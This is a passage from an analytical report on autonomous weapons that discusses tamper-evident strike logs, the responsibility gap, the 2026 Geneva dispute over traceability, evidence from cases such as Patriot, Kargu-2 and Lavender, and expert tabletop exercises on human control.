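| 3. Seconds to call off the dive | 4 | (289 + 4)² = 85,849, so 849 | 4 | (489 + 4)² = 243,049, so 049 |

The officer changed only the first entry, but that changed all three hashes. If the army deposited the last hash, 849, with an outside body on the evening of the strike, it committed itself to all three entries without revealing any of them. If the army later produces the altered record, the outside body can recalculate the chain, get 049 instead of 849, and conclude that someone has changed the record.

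The toy function is too weak for real use. The officer could get back to 849 by also changing the third entry from 4 to 218, because (489 + 218)² is 499,849. A standard function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second record with the same hash as a given one.

The deposit is essential because a state that keeps the whole chain to itself can alter an entry and recalculate everything after it. A state that makes deposits can still alter whatever it has added since the last one, so daily deposits protect better than monthly ones. Two refinements make the method more acceptable to armed forces. If the computer adds a long random number to each entry, outsiders cannot work out the contents by hashing every plausible entry and comparing the results. If it builds the chain from hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves,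 the state can later disclose one entry and keep the others secret.

### What a sealed record can miss

A seal shows that nobody has changed a record since the deposit, but the record may have been wrong from the start. An enemy might send the munition false satellite signals, so that its navigation system places it inside the search area when it is over a village. The log would then contain a false position, and the chain would preserve it.

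A chain shows whether someone has removed an entry from the middle, but not whether an event went unrecorded. A crew can switch off the recorder, or its designers may have left out something important, such as whether the picture on the soldier's screen was moving. A recorder that adds an entry every second, even when nothing happens, at least makes an interruption visible.

A loitering munition also destroys itself when it strikes. A modest infrared camera that takes 30 images a second, each with 640 by 512 pixels and 14 bits per pixel, produces about 31 gigabytes in half an hour. Few military radio links could send that much during the flight. The single image behind the match is only about half a megabyte, so the munition could send it before diving, unless the enemy is jamming the link. Jamming also prevents the soldier from intervening, so investigators are likely to have the poorest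 records of the strikes that people controlled least. A hash of the image is small enough to send over a very bad link, but it is useless to investigators if the image no longer exists.

Even a complete record contains little evidence of what the soldier was thinking. An approval after half a second suggests that the soldier did not check, but a soldier who takes ten seconds may still not understand what they are approving. Two participants in the first TNO triage experiment ignored the software's reasons, and a log would have contained no objection from them, just as it would have contained none from someone who had read the reasons and agreed.

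Modern armed forces may also find it difficult to decide which machines need a recorder. The group's final report characterises an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, these components may change from one attack to the next. One drone might find the vehicle, a computer elsewhere confirm the match, and the closest munition strike. Investigators would then need a log from each machine, with synchronised clocks, and if the machines belong to different units or allied armies, any owner could withhold its logs.

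### A proposal to verify a treaty with sealed records

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, proposed using sealed records in 2013, before the Geneva talks began. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, imagined a treaty that bans autonomous attacks but allows remotely controlled weapons. Its inspectors would have a problem, because turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take no more than a change of software. Proving that a weapon contains no such software is "virtually impossible", in their view, and states would not tolerate the attempt. They therefore proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack. The procedure would work roughly like this:

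1. The operator selects a target and gives the command at a console. The console needs codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps stored in physical keys that each must guard.
2. The console saves the data from the moments up to and including the command. These could include what the operator saw and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record.
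3. A sealed device on the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because everyone would know its hardware and software.
4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly download the hashes and check that the boxes work.
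6. If there is good evidence that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks the state for its record and compares the hash.

The organisation would hold only hashes, so a thief who broke into its database would learn nothing about tactics. A falsely accused state could clear itself by producing the record, which gives law-abiding governments a reason to take part. Gubrud and Altmann, who called the scheme a "conceptual sketch", sealed the record of each engagement separately. Chaining the hashes would add some protection by letting inspectors see whether one had disappeared from a sequence.

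Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A state could film someone pressing buttons while software chose the targets, and the glass box would seal that film as readily as a real record. Faking every record would be laborious, though, and a single witness could expose it. The simpler way to cheat would be to use unregistered weapons that have no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann answered in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspections and national intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to matter strategically. In the working paper, they also expected militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That seems more plausible for large armed drones than for small munitions that an army could test in a remote field.

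The scheme also depends on a rule that the Geneva group has not accepted. The rule requires a human command for each engagement, with exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. There is no command to strike a particular vehicle in the case of the loitering munition, but a state could still seal the mission settings and the launch command. Inspectors would then check whether the munition had stayed within limits that a person set, which is closer to what most delegations mean by control.

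### Black boxes for robots

Civilian roboticists have developed such records further than arms controllers have. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that year. It would store all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", which evaluates whether an action is permissible. Investigators could then discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision" and recommend changes to prevent another accident.

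That is realistic when the governor follows written rules. If one rule is "do not fire within 200 metres of a clinic", the recorder can store the rule, the measured distance and the result. A neural network's internal states are millions of unlabelled numbers, and even a perfect copy of them does not explain why the tractor scored 83. Investigators can still use a method such as LIME, which produced the FCAS heatmaps, to find which parts of the image affected the score. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also left open what data the box should record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy.

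Some of those questions went into *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), a draft open standard from the British research project RoboTIPS. It cites standards and handbooks for recorders in cars and aircraft. RoboTIPS also staged accidents to try out investigations. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one such accident, which involved a volunteer wearing a powered frame on the upper body. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then used the testimony and the robot's log to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

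Interviews are probably the most relevant part for weapons, since a log does not record why a captain lowered a setting. But everyone in the exercise cooperated. After a wartime strike, the witnesses may be dead or on the enemy's side of the front, and the armed force that owns the log may be investigating itself. An independent body investigates most serious aircraft accidents and publishes its findings, but armies have good reasons to keep their enemies from learning how a munition recognises its targets. A sealed log makes it harder for an army to deceive its own government or a court, but only if someone has the power to demand the log.

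### Does tracing close the responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control what they do. Three years later Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. The programmer of the loitering munition did not choose the tractor, the commander could not foresee that the munition would hit it, and nobody can sensibly punish a machine. Advocates of better records sometimes suggest that tracing a strike back to its causes solves this problem.

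In the case of the tractor, a log solves much of the problem of assigning responsibility, because the difficulty was mostly a lack of information. Without a log, the captain could blame the software, the manufacturer could blame the settings, and both could blame the soldier. The log shows investigators who lowered the minimum score, who approved the update, and that the soldier had a frozen picture.

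The case is harder if the captain had kept the minimum at 90, the software had passed thousands of trials, the video link had worked and the tractor really did look like a tank. The record could then be complete and show that everyone had acted reasonably. If such errors are rare, there is a good argument that this leaves no important gap in responsibility, because soldiers with ordinary weapons also make honest mistakes and the law does not usually treat a reasonable mistake as a crime. The argument is weaker when errors are frequent enough to predict. In the earlier example, the munition had an 18% chance of choosing a wrong vehicle on each unsupervised mission without a real target in the area. An army that ordered 1,000 such missions should have expected about 180 wrong strikes, even if nobody could have foreseen any particular one. Responsibility then lies with whoever approved the missions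 on those terms, and investigators would need the records of many strikes to see the pattern.

Another response to the gap is to assign responsibility before the attack. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to hold fire if they lacked enough information, and operators to refuse to use a weapon they did not really control. Neither could "evade responsibility as a result of technical limitations of the system". The record would then only have to show who held each role. But this could be unfair to the people nearest to the weapon, whose actions are the easiest to log. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", a term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The soldier with one second of moving pictures would be an example. A court would also normally need proof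 of intent or recklessness to convict anyone of a war crime, and assigning responsibility in advance does not supply that proof.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, went further in its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in Geneva in March 2026, saying that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. A log cannot supply that control after a strike, though it can document that it was missing. The philosophers' tracing condition leads to a similar view, since it requires a person who could understand the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

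A state is legally responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any individual is to blame. This answers part of Sparrow's argument, because victims of an unlawful strike can direct their claim at the state. It also makes the evidence more important, since the state that would have to pay usually holds the log. People outside the armed forces may also have contributed to the mistake. At the Geneva group's last session, a legal adviser from the observer organisation IHLYI reminded delegates that the "private sector" consists of individuals who design, program and test weapons, and who might be responsible too. An operational log rarely contains their decisions, so tracing responsibility to them requires records of how the weapon was developed.

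### The argument over "traceable" in September 2026

The group's draft report for that session included a requirement that a weapon be predictable, explainable and traceable. Delegates who agreed that people must answer for autonomous weapons did not necessarily agree on what "traceable" meant. Some military guidance uses the word to mean that outcomes can be linked to people. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a British set of cards for discussing military ethics, calls for ways to trace decisions and outcomes to the responsible individuals or teams.

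The British delegation in Geneva understood traceability differently, as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, it said that traceability is generally "not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker". Britain considered the concept closely related to explainability. It did not object to keeping traceability if the text linked the two, but thought that referring simply to "explainability" would be clearer.

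Britain was right about how engineers usually use the word. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), reports that on 3 September a representative of the University of Nottingham offered the group a similar definition: recording, preserving and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. But replacing the word with "explainability" would have lost the requirement to keep records. The display in the FCAS demonstrator offered a kind of explanation for each detection, but such a display can work without saving anything for an investigator. Engineers investigating the strike on the tractor needed only the images and both versions of the software to show that the update had contributed to it. They could do this without being able to explain how either version of the model reached its score. For a neural network, keeping records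 is probably easier than explaining the outputs.

The two meanings also depend on each other in practice. To find who was responsible for an update, investigators need to know which version of the software was running and how it differed from the previous one. A history of the data and software identifies a responsible person only if it records who approved each change. A clearer text could have used one sentence for reconstructing what the system did and another for identifying who made which decision.

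Other delegations mostly argued over whether to keep the word. Mexico said the terms provided a basis for human control and accountability, Peru wanted the text to mention the traceability of a weapon's effects, and Spain called the requirements cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Italy described traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements, according to Hankyoreh 21. Russia, India and Israel objected that such terms were unclear. Australia was willing to accept the text but saw a difficulty in using words that have separate technical meanings.

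Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which took part as observers, suggested a way around the dispute. Utrecht's representative, speaking for both, thought that the concern about unclear terms was valid and recommended writing the substance of each term into the relevant paragraphs. Most of the terms were already reflected there in some form, but traceability was the least represented. The two institutions therefore proposed adding to the paragraph on investigations and reporting that states "should retain records such as operational logs", sufficient for them to recount and review how the weapon had functioned. The record-keeping provision could then remain in the text even if the group did not agree on the disputed terms.

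This was a much smaller request than the 2013 scheme. It used "should" instead of "must", left the logs with the state and did not mention seals, inspectors or disclosure. It also did not specify what the logs should contain, so a state could have complied with a log that omitted what the soldier saw. It would still have helped, because a court or a later government can only examine logs that were kept. The proposal also avoided the sensitive subject of source code and training data. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share either, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A duty to retain operational logs would not have required that, although reconstructing the full life cycle in the British sense could mean giving investigators access to both.

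Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the report removed the references to traceability, explainability, predictability and reliability. The states probably did not adopt the sentence on operational logs either. Human Rights Watch does not mention a duty to keep logs among the report's positive elements. Moon Ah-young of the South Korean peace organisation Peacemomo, who followed the session in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that the basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident had become weaker. She would probably not have said this if governments had just agreed to keep the logs.

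## Evidence from systems used in war

Armed forces rarely publish the logs that would show how well people control weapons in combat, so outsiders depend on official inquiries, UN investigators, officials' statements, anonymous soldiers and manufacturers. Inquiries that could examine flight recorders and question crews are the most reliable of these sources. Manufacturers' claims about their own products are the least reliable, because the companies profit from them. By this standard, the best evidence is more than twenty years old and concerns Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

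### From a wrong label to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses in both countries. The chain of events ran as follows:

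1. The Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer compared its flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, so they were very broad, and the jet met them.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.
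4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
5. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed both airmen.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They acted deliberately and followed the rules. However, they had no information except what the computer gave them, so their approval added very little to its classification.

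The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software chose the target.

American and British investigators shared information but stressed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned how the Americans had programmed, equipped, trained and directed the battery.

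### A precaution that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution contributed to the next accident.

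In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would engage at once. The missile flew towards the false target, switched on its seeker and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

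The commanders had added a human decision, but the officer who made it misunderstood what the machine would do next. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair.

The accounts differ even in this case. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile (Washington Post, 2004). In Hawley's version, there was no object behind the track, and the crew may never have known that they had fired at an aircraft. The first account suggests that operators misidentified an aircraft, and the second that they failed to recognise a radar error, which would need a different remedy.

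### How often Patriot was wrong

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were against Iraqi missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 flights.

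Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong shots. Such a low error rate is hard to detect in ordinary testing. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 flights without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 20,500.

The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, eight of them with confirmed success, and none caused damage. But the board found that the largely automatic operating procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The full report is classified.

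### Warnings before the war

Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the army did not cover it in the crews' training. The army's board of inquiry judged the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley had warned in 1992 about over-reliance on automation, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions.

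Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the failures further back, to a software procurement process that let soldiers comment only when the design was nearly finished. His account is supported by an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough without restarting it for the error to matter.

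Ding also shows how an inquiry can concentrate on the people nearest to the weapon. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system. One rival explanation is that accidents are inevitable in systems this complex and fast. Ding accepts that this explanation fits the false tracks fairly well, since few people would have predicted them, but not that it fits the identification faults, which were known.

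*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines Patriot and the *Vincennes*, along with the airliners that air defences shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. The use of air defence systems provides the closest thing to a long record of people supervising automated weapons. However, it tests supervision under unfavourable conditions, because crews seldom have more than a few minutes to decide.

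After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. This prevented further accidents, but missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission, so Patriot played little further part in the war. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

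### The drone in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described its use in 2020 by forces allied with the government in Tripoli. In a passage reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

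The experts described how the weapons were programmed but did not show that one struck after its link was cut, and their use of "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit the troops. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that they did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. In a table of weapons transfers elsewhere in their report, they call the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition". Many newspapers nevertheless took their account as the first case of a machine choosing to kill someone.

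Evidence from a UN panel would normally rank just below that from an official inquiry. But according to the French defence site Theatrum Belli, the war and the pandemic kept this panel's experts from working on the ground, and they relied mainly on testimony and social media. The site doubts that anyone could show that the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio signals.

The denials come from interested parties. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. The chief executive of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, said that an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. Yet STM had advertised that the Kargu-2 could use machine learning against vehicles and people, and has since promoted a version that homes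 in on radio signals as "fully autonomous". The newer version does not disprove the denial about 2020, but the company evidently describes autonomy differently to customers and to critics.

### Why wreckage and video seldom settle the question

Whether a drone like the Kargu-2 is autonomous depends mostly on its software and settings. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," the analyst Zachary Kallenborn said in an article that Rešlová reproduces. Most of the evidence outsiders can collect shows which weapon was used, not whether a person or software chose the target.

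| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The make and model | Which mode the weapon was in, unless its memory survived |
| Video from the munition | What the camera saw, perhaps with a box around the target | Whether a person or the software placed the box |
| Jamming in the area | The operator probably lost contact | Whether the operator had already chosen the target |
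| Radio intercepts | The munition was exchanging data with someone | Whether that person was making the decision |
| Testimony from the crew | Who chose the target, and how | Whether the account is true |

The UN panel's own work illustrates the first row. The panel used pictures of wreckage to identify one weapon in its table of transfers, and reported more than 80% confidence in the identification. It could not have learned from such pictures how anyone had used the weapon.

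For decision-support software, physical evidence is nearly useless. A bomb leaves the same crater whether an analyst found the building or a program did.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegation about decision-support software concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

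The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking each of the 37,000 for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Such a check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. It would miss most errors but still produce a record of human approval for every strike.

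Six first-hand accounts are stronger evidence than one, but the sources are anonymous and all spoke to the same journalist. The military's denial is official, but it comes from the accused party. Both sides accept that a computer system organised information about suspected militants and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about what the system concluded and how carefully anyone checked its conclusions. Timestamped approval logs would resolve the second disagreement, but only the military could release them.

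### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a reason to automate the end of a drone's flight. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by video, but the picture breaks up near the ground or close to a jammer, and the drone misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact.

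Unlike the soldier with the searching munition, the pilot has chosen a specific target. But the pilot gives up the chance to change course at the last moment, perhaps for only a few seconds, if a civilian car stops alongside the target, for example. The same camera and processor could also run software that searches for targets by itself, so an observer who recovers such a drone faces the difficulty described above.

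Public evidence for drones that choose their own targets is weaker. Campaigners at the November 2026 review conference said that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances" in conflict zones but had not spread widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaigners want a treaty quickly, which gave them an incentive to describe wider use, so their modest estimate is more believable.

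### AI in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before the Geneva group met. Varella (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the US military used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in the war. The article treats this as part of the use of AI for targeting. Shortly before, the US government had pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use, which forbid fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

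During the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Manufacturers rarely give evidence against their own products, and this statement deserves more weight than marketing claims, although a company can also gain from a reputation for caution. OpenAI, a competitor, then agreed to supply its own models. The reported contract rules out using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The scope of this restriction depends on the policy, which the department can rewrite.

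None of this establishes what the model did in the war. "AI for targeting" can mean summarising reports, ranking buildings or recommending a weapon, and an error in a summary is easier to catch than an error in a ranked list that an officer has a minute to approve. Varella relies on press reports, and her organisation wants a treaty. Her account is good evidence that delegates were thinking about the issue, but much weaker evidence about any particular strike.

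The war has also brought new cases of friendly fire. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March, and on 4 December an F-16 went down after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The pilot ejected safely, and the military is still investigating. It is too early to call either incident a failure of automation or a purely human failure.

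### Can autonomy make strikes more precise?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons should be compared with people, who panic, tire and misread screens. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, set out their case in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. He noted that human conduct is "not always a very high standard" and that, if machines could comply with the law better than people, states might have a duty to use them.

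Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate in Ukraine from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attacker misses almost six times for each hit at a 15% success rate, but only once for every three hits at 75%. Where people live near the front, fewer misses could well mean fewer civilian deaths.

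These are broad estimates made during a war, without controlled trials. They measure whether a drone reaches its target but not whether that target was lawful. Terminal guidance is just as effective at hitting a wrongly chosen target, such as an ambulance. If each drone becomes more effective, an army may also attack more targets instead of using fewer drones.

Patriot's record supports both sides of the argument. Its automation did what no crew could have done by hand against ballistic missiles, and Hawley, despite his criticism, thinks highly automated operation is clearly necessary against a mass attack. Operators who distrust the system and intervene too often could let missiles through. But those missiles could not be confused with civilians, and three airmen were killed under the same procedures when the target was ambiguous.

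People make such mistakes too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 on a refuelling mission. The navy's investigation identified a lack of integrated training between the ship and its carrier group as one cause, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. To show that autonomy protects civilians, its supporters would need to compare civilian casualties per strike in similar missions with and without it. Neither Bondar's success rates nor Patriot's interceptions allow that comparison, so the claim remains plausible for some uses but unproven in general.

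### What the talks made of these cases

Evidence about Patriot reached diplomats mainly through researchers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Hawley's account of the system in a series that included a primer on autonomous weapons for UN delegates. The Libyan case got more attention, though there was less evidence for it. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* used it to argue that governments should finally settle their definitions.

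In August 2021, five months after the UN panel's report, the Red Cross told the Geneva group that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It said its proposed rules were in line with this practice, but warned that armed forces were interested in wider uses. Evidence of restraint thus served as an argument for a treaty, because states would have to give up little of their existing practice.

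The Iran war was the background to the March 2026 session. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations considered too weak. Varella links this position to the American military's use of AI and its dispute with Anthropic. The timing makes the link plausible, but the United States had objected to treating human control as a separate legal requirement well before the war. In November, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued more generally that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

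Delegates could also set several of these cases aside because they fall outside the draft's description of an autonomous weapon.

| Case | Best public evidence | Covered by the draft's description? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, automatic mode | Official inquiries | Probably, though an operator can stop it |
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Official inquiries | No, because an operator authorises each launch |
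| Kargu-2 in Libya | UN panel, denied by Turkey and the manufacturer | Only if it selected its own targets |
| Lavender | Anonymous officers, denied by the military | No, because people approved the strikes |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Researchers' estimates | Probably not, if the pilot chose the target |
| Claude in the Iran war | Press reports | Not if it only advised people |

A rule based on this description would therefore exclude most decision-support software, even where officers approve three names a minute. It would also be easy to evade, because a government accused of using an autonomous weapon could reply, as Turkey did, that a person gave the final order, and outsiders usually could not check this.

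## Tabletop exercises and surveys of officers, experts and the public

Armies rarely let outsiders watch their crews at work, so it is easier to ask people how much control a weapon needs and whether they would accept its use. Researchers have asked experts from 75 countries, American officers and tens of thousands of members of the public. Most of these people have never used such a weapon, so their answers don't indicate whether a supervisor would stop a wrong strike. But the answers help establish whether experts reach the same decision when they apply a phrase such as "human control", and how much opposition a government might face at home.

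### How much control experts want at each step of an attack

Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* describes a side event at the Geneva talks in April 2018 where speakers took their audience through several hypothetical missions. UNIDIR did something similar on a larger scale between September 2020 and June 2021, when it ran six regional tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a military scenario in discussion. The 198 participants were technical, military and legal experts, some nominated by governments and the others invited by UNIDIR.

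Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarise the results. All four scenarios were set on land, in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether it was inhabited, whether the attackers knew its location, and how much danger the attack posed to civilians. For each step of the attack, the experts chose one of four options:

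- Direct control: the operator performs the step and the system has no autonomy.
- Approval ("human in the loop"): the system does the work, but a person must validate specific actions.
- Supervision ("human on the loop"): the system acts by itself while a person watches and can correct or stop it.
- No involvement ("human off the loop"): the system acts without supervision.

| Step | What the experts tended to choose |
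|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | The most autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards supervision or no involvement. Lawyers preferred approval where civilians were in more danger. |
| Make the final checks | More control where civilians were in danger. Lawyers leaned towards direct control, while the others also considered approval acceptable. |
| Engage | The strictest control in most scenarios. If the attackers knew the target's location and civilians were in little or no danger, opinion split almost equally across all four options. |
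| Assess the result | The widest spread. Technical experts and lawyers mostly chose direct control or approval, and military experts chose anything except direct control. |

Few participants wanted humans to control every step directly or to have no involvement in any step. Beyond that, "consensus did not emerge". UNIDIR asked the technical experts what was feasible, the military experts what was useful and the lawyers what was legal, so the result does not quite show that experts who look at the same facts cannot agree on what human control requires. A lawyer who chose direct control and an engineer who chose approval might have agreed if asked the same question. The four-way split over engaging a low-risk target is more striking, but Persi Paoli and colleagues do not break it down by profession.

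The experts also had to make their own assumptions about the enemy's capabilities, which the scenarios left out even though some participants considered this information essential. Supervision may seem sufficient to someone who expects a clear radio link, but it will seem of little value if they expect the enemy to jam it. Even the military experts disagreed about jamming. Some valued autonomous weapons because they keep working without a link, and others worried that a commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing.

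UNIDIR concluded that a system that performs every step without any human control or supervision is not feasible, desirable or legal. Governments can accept that conclusion without giving up much, because it does not cover weapons that involve a person in only some steps. For example, a soldier using a loitering munition sets the search area and can inspect the result afterwards, but nobody approves the strike itself.

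The exercises covered only the attack. After a pilot, UNIDIR dropped the earlier military decisions, such as vetting targets and estimating civilian harm, to leave more time for discussion. It also excluded development, testing, legal review and planning software. The results therefore cannot show where control belongs across a weapon's whole life, which is the main subject of Australia's "system of control". Participants insisted that the steps depend on one another. How much autonomy they would allow in the final checks depended on how much the system already had in finding the target.

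UNIDIR meant the exercises to support the Geneva group, which had a mandate to produce consensus recommendations by the end of 2021 but did not. SIPRI later ran a scenario exercise that was closer to drafting. SIPRI says participants discussed which prohibitions, limits and requirements particular uses would need. Bruun (2024) used the results to identify possible elements of a "two-tiered approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. SIPRI's exercise seems a better use of experts' time, since a negotiator can do more with a proposed limit than with a preference for one kind of loop. Article 36 made a similar point at the May 2025 consultation. Varella reports that the group called phrases such as "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance.

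### Officers and trust

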